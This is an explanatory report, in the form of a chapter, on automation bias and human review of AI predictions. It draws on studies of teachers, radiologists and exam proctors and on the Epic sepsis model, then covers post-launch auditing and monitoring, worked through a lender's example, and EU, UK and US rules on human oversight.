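The direction of an error can also affect whether experts correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

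When teachers believed that a colleague had given the overly harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair one. When they believed that an AI had given it, the average gap was 1.58 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

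The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but on average teachers rated its ability below a colleague's, even when the mark was harsh. The task was also easier than most real reviews because the list made the right answer nearly obvious. The result is still a good reason for a lender to measure separately how often underwriters catch wrong refusals and wrong approvals. If underwriters are more inclined to accept a harsh error from software, more applicants will be wrongly refused.

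### Before or after the expert's own judgement

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make experts commit to an answer before they see the prediction. In the heart-sound experiment, this did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so this difference could be due to chance. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that answering first protects people from a failing system.

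Participants' unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. Once the AI became unreliable, these answers were better than the final ones, because participants had often been right at first and then changed their minds.

An organisation could therefore keep the expert's first answer, without inviting a revision, and have a second expert settle disagreements with the model, as in the earlier example with independent errors. The second expert should not know which answer came from the model. This takes more expert time, because an expert has to assess every file under review from the beginning, but doing so may help experts keep their skills. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

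Another option, part of Rajpurkar's proposal, is to show the prediction only to experts who are unsure of their own answer. Ramesh and colleagues report that, in the radiologist experiment, errors were 10 percentage points lower with AI when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists worse when they were already confident that disease was absent.

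Under this rule, a radiologist who is confident and wrong never sees the prediction that might have prompted a second look. The rule also depends on the AI working properly. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less confident as the system deteriorated, so a rule based on their confidence would have shown them more of its recommendations as those became worse.

### Showing uncertainty

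The radiologists saw probabilities, which contain more information than a bare "disease" or "no disease", but they still did worse when the probabilities were in the middle of the range. This happened even though they had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started. It may be hard to know what to do with a figure such as 45 percent, particularly for someone who is already fairly sure of the answer.

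If the experts are good without the model, the screen could replace an uncertain prediction with a notice that no reliable one is available. The simulation of emergency departments described earlier supports this only in part, because withholding doubtful predictions made decisions worse where the model was better than the clinicians. An organisation should therefore compare how accurate its own experts are on uncertain cases with and without the prediction.

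Schlicker and colleagues recommend showing indicators of uncertainty so that doctors can recognise a malfunction, but their experiment did not include any. Participants saw only the system's recommendation and had read beforehand a single figure for its past accuracy. That figure was out of date by the second block and may have encouraged them to trust the system for too long.

Recent accuracy on similar cases would probably be more useful than overall accuracy. The lender could tell its underwriters that 12 of the last 60 refusals it checked for applicants with several employers were wrong. This would warn them about the nurse's application even if the model's confidence score were high.

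### Giving explanations

Many systems provide explanations meant to show why they made a prediction, for instance by highlighting part of an image. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. In their study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician assessed two cases without AI and then six with it, and the predictions for three of those six came from a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

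*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased predictions. A highlighted area on an image shows which part influenced the model, but a clinician still has to work out whether the model drew the right conclusion from it.

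Other studies also found that explanations added little to the effect of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for simulated patients. Advice with a simple explanation influenced their prescriptions no more than advice without one. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them, so a satisfaction survey would be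 a poor way to choose between designs.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree will improve their results when the advice is right, but would worsen them when it is wrong, which is when expert review is supposed to help.

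Experts may also give explanations little attention. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians spent 17.2 seconds on each image with the prediction alone and 19.6 seconds when they also had an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the expert can check it against other evidence. For the nurse's loan, the underwriter would learn only that income was low from a list of the most important variables. If the underwriter were told that the software counted salary from one employer and ignored three other payers, they could look for the missing income in the nurse's bank statements.

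### Supplying independent evidence

In the X-ray experiment, the average distance between the radiologists' assessments and the specialists' opinion fell by 4 percent when the radiologists saw the clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had received.

However, Agarwal and colleagues found that the history improved radiologists' own judgement, but found no sign that it helped them combine that judgement with the AI's prediction any better. An organisation can therefore expect some benefit from giving reviewers the original documents, but it should not assume that this will correct automation bias.

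An experiment at the Duolingo English Test shows that reviewers can follow a false alert even when they have independent evidence. People take this exam online at home, and universities use the results for admissions. An AI system looks for typing rhythms that suggest someone is copying a text instead of composing an answer. Human proctors then watch the recording and decide whether the person cheated.

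Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, selected 170 sessions in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found any cheating. They attached fake alerts to these sessions and mixed the sessions into the proctors' ordinary work as seeded cases. The test takers already had their results, so the experiment could not harm them. Proctors rejected only 50 percent of the fake alerts. Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, explained that these were experienced reviewers who regularly scored above 90 percent on the company's accuracy checks.

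The proctors' guidelines may have contributed to the problem by listing "irregular typing patterns" as a sign of copying. That was what the AI had supposedly detected, so a proctor could treat the alert as evidence that the alert was correct. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they counted the same shadow twice.

### Requiring a reason

Duolingo then changed the guidelines. It removed irregular typing from the list, added outside sources such as a second screen or notes, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 170 sessions about five months after the first one. This time proctors rejected 71 percent of the fake alerts.

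The average concealed large differences between groups of test takers:

| Nationality of test taker | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors were far more likely to uphold a false accusation against a Chinese test taker than against an American, Canadian or French one. The new guidelines narrowed that gap, but a significant difference remained for Indian test takers. Each rate is based on only 15 to 30 people, so the estimates are uncertain. The researchers also compared two periods instead of randomly assigning proctors to guidelines, so something else may have changed between them.

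Proctors also rejected a larger share of the genuine alerts (those the AI had actually produced), up from 9 to 13 percent. Nobody knows how many of these alerts were correct, so the proctors may have cleared more innocent people, missed more cheats, or both.

Suppose 10 of every 100 genuine alerts were false, and proctors treated them like the fake ones. The new guidelines would then clear about two more innocent people per 100 alerts and let about two more cheats through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Genuine alerts that are false may also be harder to reject than the fake ones, because something in the person's typing triggered them.

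The revised rule required evidence for upholding an alert but none for rejecting it. This makes experts less likely to uphold a false alert but more likely to reject a correct one, so an organisation should require evidence for whichever decision does more harm when it is wrong. The lender could require underwriters to identify a supporting document before they confirm a refusal.

The experiment tested an instruction to find evidence, not a requirement to write down a reason. A written reason could help if it refers to something specific, such as a bank statement. But a reviewer who must fill in a box hundreds of times a month may start pasting the same sentence, such as "agrees with model", which gives no evidence.

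The form should also have separate questions about the prediction and the decision. Ortmann Lee gives the example of a system that detects headphones during an exam. If it flags a hearing aid, it has correctly detected an object in the ear, but the test taker has broken no rule. A proctor who can answer only "yes" or "no" will say "no" to protect the test taker, and the developers may then record a detection error that did not occur.

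### Limiting pace

Ortmann Lee recommends slowing reviewers down when a decision could seriously affect someone's life. Very fast review is a problem, since nobody can examine a medical claim in a second or two. But the talk presents no test of slower review, and the experiments suggest that extra time alone is not enough. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still followed many wrong recommendations. The radiologists had no time limit and spent nearly three minutes on each patient.

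Faster review is not always worse. In the study by Playford and colleagues, AI reduced the time cardiologists spent on a scan from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes, and their accuracy did not fall. A lender that judged its underwriters by speed alone could not tell this kind of time saving from careless approval.

The number of alerts may matter more than the minimum time for each one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as alerts were repeated, and in which doctors performing colonoscopies responded less to the software's prompts over a series of procedures. Reviewers who receive many unnecessary alerts may begin to ignore the useful ones. A better routing rule can reduce the number of unnecessary alerts. Regular breaks may help with the decline in accuracy that researchers observed among radiologists over a morning of reading mammograms.

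If a lender wants to slow its underwriters down, it should tie the delay to a useful task. An underwriter can read email until a 60-second timer runs out. A requirement to open the bank statements before confirming a refusal is harder to get around, although the underwriter could still open them without reading them.

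## Checking the model and the reviewers after launch

Tests before launch show how well a model and its reviewers handled past cases. After launch, new kinds of cases arrive, reviewers settle into habits and engineers alter the software around the model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data all change. The resulting drift is easy to miss because a model can become less accurate while the usual measures of system health, such as memory use, stay normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

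Reviewers often miss a decline too, as the heart-sound experiment showed, so an organisation needs regular checks that do not depend on them. Each month the lender should log its predictions, reviews and outcomes, and audit a random sample of decisions, including some that no underwriter saw. It should also place some deliberately wrong predictions among the underwriters' files, compare the results by group and over time, and act on what it finds.

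### What to log

For every application, the lender should keep the facts as the model received them, the model's version, the score, the cutoff and why the routing rule did or did not send the file to an underwriter. For reviewed files, it should also keep what the underwriter saw, what they decided and why. It can add outcomes later, when a borrower repays or defaults or a refused applicant appeals.

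The version matters because a model can change without the lender's knowledge. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a cloud provider's update can silently alter how an application behaves, and recommend running tests continuously instead of only at release. The lender could score the same 200 old applications every night. If the scores change, someone has changed the model or its input data.

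Logs are of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on them. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations could apply responsible AI in working systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, fewer tested them under realistic conditions, and they rarely connected a warning from the system to a person accountable for it. Another team might have picked different studies, since the reviewers' initial agreement on which full papers to include was low (kappa = 0.28).

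### Counting overrides

The override count is the easiest signal to collect. If underwriters perform as expected, in the 1,000 files they review each month they will correct about 175 of the 250 wrong predictions and wrongly change about 15 (2 percent) of the correct ones, for a total of about 190 overrides. Chance will rarely move the total below about 165 or above about 215.

Only 20 overrides in a month, or 2 percent of all the files, would suggest that underwriters were approving predictions without checking them. The lender would see that rate if underwriters changed wrong predictions no more often than correct ones. But the model may also have improved, or the routing rule may have started sending underwriters easier files.

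A normal override count can be misleading too. Underwriters who overrode 19 percent of files at random would also produce 190 overrides, but would correct only about 48 errors and add about 142, so someone has to check a sample of both overrides and acceptances. If the underwriters are performing as expected, about 8 of every 100 overrides and 9 of every 100 acceptances will be wrong. Scaled up to the whole month, those figures give about 175 errors corrected and 75 missed, a catch rate of 70 percent.

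### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

The other 9,000 decisions contain 150 errors, a rate of 1.7 percent. A random sample of 300 should contain about five errors. The lender could easily find three or eight, so it needs to know how much it can conclude from a sample of this size.

Suppose the auditors find no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of drawing *n* decisions without a single error is

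(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9 percent. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough for the lender to rule out a 1 percent error rate, which would mean 90 wrong decisions a month out of 9,000. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

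Measuring a rate takes a larger sample than showing that it is low. To estimate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 percent confidence, the lender needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*².

To estimate a rate of 2 percent with a margin of one percentage point, the lender would need to audit about 750 decisions (3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0001). Halving the margin would take four times as many. The lender could audit 250 a month and combine three months, but the result would be a quarterly average, which might hide a sudden change in the last few weeks.

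The auditors' own mistakes can distort the measured error rate. An underwriter who audits the 300 decisions with the usual catch rate and false-override rate will, on average, find 3.5 of the five real errors and wrongly object to about six correct decisions. The audit will then report an error rate of about 3 percent, nearly double the true one. A second expert should settle every objection, which removes most of the false ones but does not recover the errors the first auditor missed. If two people read every file independently, at least one of them should notice about 91 percent of the errors, but this takes twice the work. Auditors should work from the original documents and should not see the prediction until they have decided.

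### Seeded cases

A lender can measure the catch rate directly by seeding cases with predictions it knows are wrong, whereas audits rely on errors that someone finds later. To seed a case, the lender takes a closed application with a known answer, attaches a false prediction and places it among the current files. The software must block the resulting decision so that no letter goes out. Underwriters should know that some files are seeded, but not which ones.

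With 20 seeded cases a month, the lender would have 100 after five months. If reviewers caught about 70 percent of them, the lender could measure the catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Each of its eight underwriters would have seen only 12 or 13 cases, too few to rank the underwriters.

Seeded cases should resemble the model's real mistakes. If the false predictions are absurd, such as a predicted default for a wealthy applicant with no debts, underwriters will catch nearly all of them and the lender will overestimate what share of real errors the underwriters catch. Errors found in earlier audits, like the nurse's refusal, make better seeded cases.

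Airports use the same method to test the people who watch X-ray screens. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the item was artificial. This lets managers measure how well screeners detect threats, even though a screener may never see a real bomb.

People miss some real threats because such threats are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found a similar effect in 125 new US airport officers searching simulated bags. The officers did better on rare threats after a short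 session in which half the bags contained a threat and they received feedback.

The two experiments suggest that seeded cases can improve performance as well as measure it, though neither tested artificial threats in live screening. The benefit would probably be small for the lender's reviewers, since a quarter of the files they see already contain errors. It could be larger for auditors of the unreviewed decisions, fewer than one in 50 of which are wrong.

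### Comparing groups and months

An average error rate can hide a much higher error rate for one group. Of the 9,000 unreviewed decisions, 300 concern agency workers like the nurse, and 60 of those are wrong. A random audit of 300 of the 9,000 would include about ten decisions on agency workers, two of them wrong. Those two errors could make an attentive auditor suspicious, but ten decisions are too few to measure the group's error rate.

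The lender could then audit 100 agency workers and 200 other applicants, and would expect to find 20 errors in the first sample and two in the second. To estimate the overall error rate, it should weight each group by its real size. Twenty percent of the 300 agency workers is 60 errors, and 1 percent of the 8,700 other applicants is 87, which makes 147 errors in 9,000 decisions, or 1.6 percent. Simply adding the samples together would give 22 errors in 300, or 7 percent, which is too high because agency workers make up a much larger share of the audit than of all decisions.

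To compare months, the lender needs a rule for when to investigate a bad result. If the monthly audit of 300 usually contains five errors, it will contain ten or more by chance in about 3 percent of months, or once every two and a half years. If the true error rate doubles, the audit will contain at least ten errors in about 54 percent of months, so a lender that investigates at ten has a 90 percent chance of noticing within three months. Raising the threshold to 12 would make false alarms much rarer but would detect the doubling in only 30 percent of months.

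The lender can get faster warnings by monitoring the incoming data. A sudden rise in applications with no recorded income, for example, may reveal a failed data feed weeks before an audit could. Such changes help the lender decide which files to audit next, but they don't prove that predictions have become worse, since the model may handle the new applications well.

### Missing and distorted outcomes

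Several things can distort real outcomes, although they seem a better standard than an auditor's opinion. The simplest is delay, since a borrower may default two years after taking the loan, when the lender may have already replaced the model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier event as a "canary", such as survival to five days for a model that predicts survival to 30. The lender could track missed payments in the first three months. It should still check this early measure against final outcomes, because the borrowers who miss early payments may not be those who later default.

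The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can find wrong approvals in its records but not wrong refusals. The audit partly solves this, because an auditor can see that the nurse's income figure was wrong without knowing whether she would have repaid. To test the scores themselves, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

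Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants it would normally refuse, each with a predicted default risk of 0.14. A good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $8,000. If the model is right, 14 will default and the lender will lose $26,000. If only six default, the lender will gain $46,000 and learn that the model overestimates their risk. Keeping the loans small would limit both the lender's losses and the harm to borrowers who cannot repay. Credit records showing whether refused applicants repaid other lenders are a cheaper source of evidence, but applicants who borrowed elsewhere may differ from those who did not.

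When clinicians prevent an event that a model predicted, the model can look less accurate than it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) analyse this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would become seriously ill without treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of the 100, and treatment prevents illness in half of those 60. Only 30 of the 150 flagged patients then become ill, so 20 percent of the alerts appear correct when 40 percent were. The model also appears to have found 30 of 70 cases, or 43 percent, when it found 60 percent of those who would have become ill without treatment.

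A hospital could withhold the model's output from some patients at random and measure its accuracy on them, but that may deny them useful care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many illnesses the model's use prevented and adding them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (illnesses prevented / number of alerts).

In the example, this gives 20 percent plus 30/150, which is the correct 40 percent. The estimate of illnesses prevented is based on how much more often clinicians intervened after launch and how well the intervention works. In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. However, a hospital must know the treatment's real effect and can never be sure it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient. *Feedback loops in intensive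 care unit prognostic models* (2025) instead recommends models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Ideally, developers would train them on data from randomised trials.

When reviewers accept a model's wrong predictions, labels based on their decisions make the model look more accurate than it is. If underwriters override only 20 of 1,000 predictions and the lender treats their decisions as correct, the model will appear 98 percent accurate even if a quarter of its predictions are wrong. The lender can avoid this by judging the model against labels from experts who have not seen its predictions, or against evidence such as bank statements.

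### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how much these distortions can matter. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

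In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight people to find one case.

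Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

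A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients were real candidates for earlier treatment, but staff would have received alerts in about 38 hospitalisations to find each one.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much the model relied on clinicians' own actions. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre:

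| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases found |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Before there were signs of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Performance may have fallen partly because so little is known about a patient early in a stay, but a hospital that looked only at the first row would have badly overestimated the model's value.

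Some hospitals had better results. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Epic's warning system with about 600 patients. Afterwards, the people who ran the trial considered it unethical not to use the system. They had focused much of their effort on how staff responded to alerts, so the trial tested the staff response as well as the model. A weak model may still help if it prompts busy people to act sooner, but this account comes from the people who introduced the system.

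Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It released the new version in 2022, replacing its old definition of sepsis with an international consensus definition. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using data from their own past patients.

The largest independent test of this version is Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and compares them at the threshold that finds 60 percent of sepsis cases:

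| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or raised far too many alerts. Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

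The last row of the table matters because the model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria in that hour before their blood count was available. If Michigan counted those patients as missed, the share of cases found would fall from 60 to about 42 percent.

The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because patients counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not study whether the model saved lives.

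By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Returning corrections to the model

An override shows that an underwriter disagreed with a prediction, but not what the engineers should change. In the nurse's case, the error came from software that ignored three of her four payers. If the engineers retrained the model on her approved file without fixing the income figure, they would train it to treat a very low income as a sign of a good borrower. They should first sort corrections by cause, and retrain only on cases where the model had correct data but still made a wrong prediction.

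The lender also needs to check the underwriters' corrections. If it used their final decisions on the 1,000 reviewed files as training labels, 90 labels would be wrong, because the underwriters missed 75 errors and introduced 15. A second expert should judge the overrides and a sample of the acceptances without knowing which answer came from the model. The training data should also include audited decisions from the other 9,000 files, or the new model will learn too much from unusual cases.

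Before release, the engineers should test the new model on files that neither version was trained on, with separate results for groups such as agency workers. A collection of past errors is also useful for testing, because a model that fixes one problem can bring back another. The new version can then run silently for a few weeks, making predictions that nobody acts on. The hospitals in the Epic study did the reverse, letting the old model score patients in the background after the new one took over.

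The expected figures change with the model. If retraining halves the errors in the reviewed files to 125, the lender should expect about 105 overrides instead of 190, so the fall is not by itself a sign that the underwriters have become careless. The lender also needs to measure their catch rate again, because the remaining errors may be harder to see.

US rules for medical devices use a similar sequence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must follow their plans exactly. The FDA published its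 final guidance on these plans in August 2025.

The FDA's advice on monitoring is less settled. A draft quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* recommends that manufacturers have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan". According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, such a plan would set out how the company will detect a change in performance, look for causes such as a shift in the incoming data, and deploy a correction. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

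The FDA is also paying ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, to independently track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the contract in December 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so for now a hospital still has to find its own model's failures.

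### Who may suspend the system

Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, has urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A lender needs to make the same decisions before launch. Otherwise, the people who notice a problem may spend weeks looking for someone willing to act while the software keeps sending refusals.

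The manager on duty in the underwriting department should be able to stop automatic decisions without asking permission. Restarting them should require approval from both the head of credit risk and someone outside the team that built the model. Stopping should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary pause delays some loans, while a continuing failure can lead to hundreds of people being refused when they should have been approved.

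The lender could agree on triggers such as these:

| What the lender sees in a month | How often chance would cause it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more errors in an audit of 300 | About 3% of months | Audit another 300 at once, and suspend automatic refusals if the result is similar |
| Underwriters catch nine or fewer of 20 seeded cases | About 2% of months | Have a second underwriter read the accepted predictions |
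| Fewer than 150 overrides | Well under 1% of months | Audit the acceptances and look for changes in the model or routing rule |
| A tenth of applications arrive without an income figure | Depends on the data feed | Suspend automatic refusals immediately |

The trigger levels are a matter of judgement, and a lender with more at stake per decision should accept more false alarms. The lender should set these levels in advance, before anyone has a failing system to defend. Someone should also be able to suspend the system when no trigger has been reached, since a single well-documented complaint may reveal a serious fault before any monthly count does.

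Suspension is practical only if the lender has another way to make decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 applications at 30 minutes each would take about 42 underwriters, and the lender employs eight. Wong and colleagues similarly could not switch off both sepsis models for a silent comparison, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. The lender could keep the previous version of its model ready for use, or stop only the refusals and let automatic approvals continue. If only agency workers are affected, it could send their 300 applications to underwriters, which would take 150 hours, and leave the rest of the system running.

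## What the law accepts as human review

A lender can review some files carefully and still break the law in how it treats the applicants whose files nobody reads. Legislators have approached human review in different ways. The EU AI Act requires organisations to make certain systems possible to oversee. Data protection law protects people from important decisions in which nobody took a meaningful part, and several US states reserve some medical decisions for a clinician. In December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

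| Law | Core requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people must be able to oversee and override a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards for people subject to such decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
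| California Senate Bill 1120 | A clinician must make any denial based on medical necessity | In force since 1 January 2025 |

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there.

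Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires the provider to help them remain aware of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

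Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

Neither article requires a person to examine every decision. A credit manager who monitors refusals and can halt lending might satisfy them even if underwriters read only a tenth of the files. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

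A system can count as high-risk because of its use or as part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The essential services area covers credit scoring, except to detect financial fraud, and decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that claim, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption, so a model that scores loan applicants remains high-risk.

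The eight high-risk areas in Annex III include justice and critical infrastructure. Healthcare is not one of them, although the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety lists "justice, healthcare and critical infrastructure" among the annex's high-risk uses. The annex covers only some uses related to healthcare, such as eligibility for public healthcare, the pricing of health insurance and the triage of emergency patients. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under the rules for regulated products. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) places the EU's medical-device regulations among the product laws in Annex I. AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if it has a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment.

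The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Institute's statement that these systems "may only operate" under Article 14 is therefore premature.

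Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to define how providers can comply. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems.

### Decisions by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software learned from examples. This matters for systems like Michigan's because the AI Act largely excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

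Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation, such as a lender, may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

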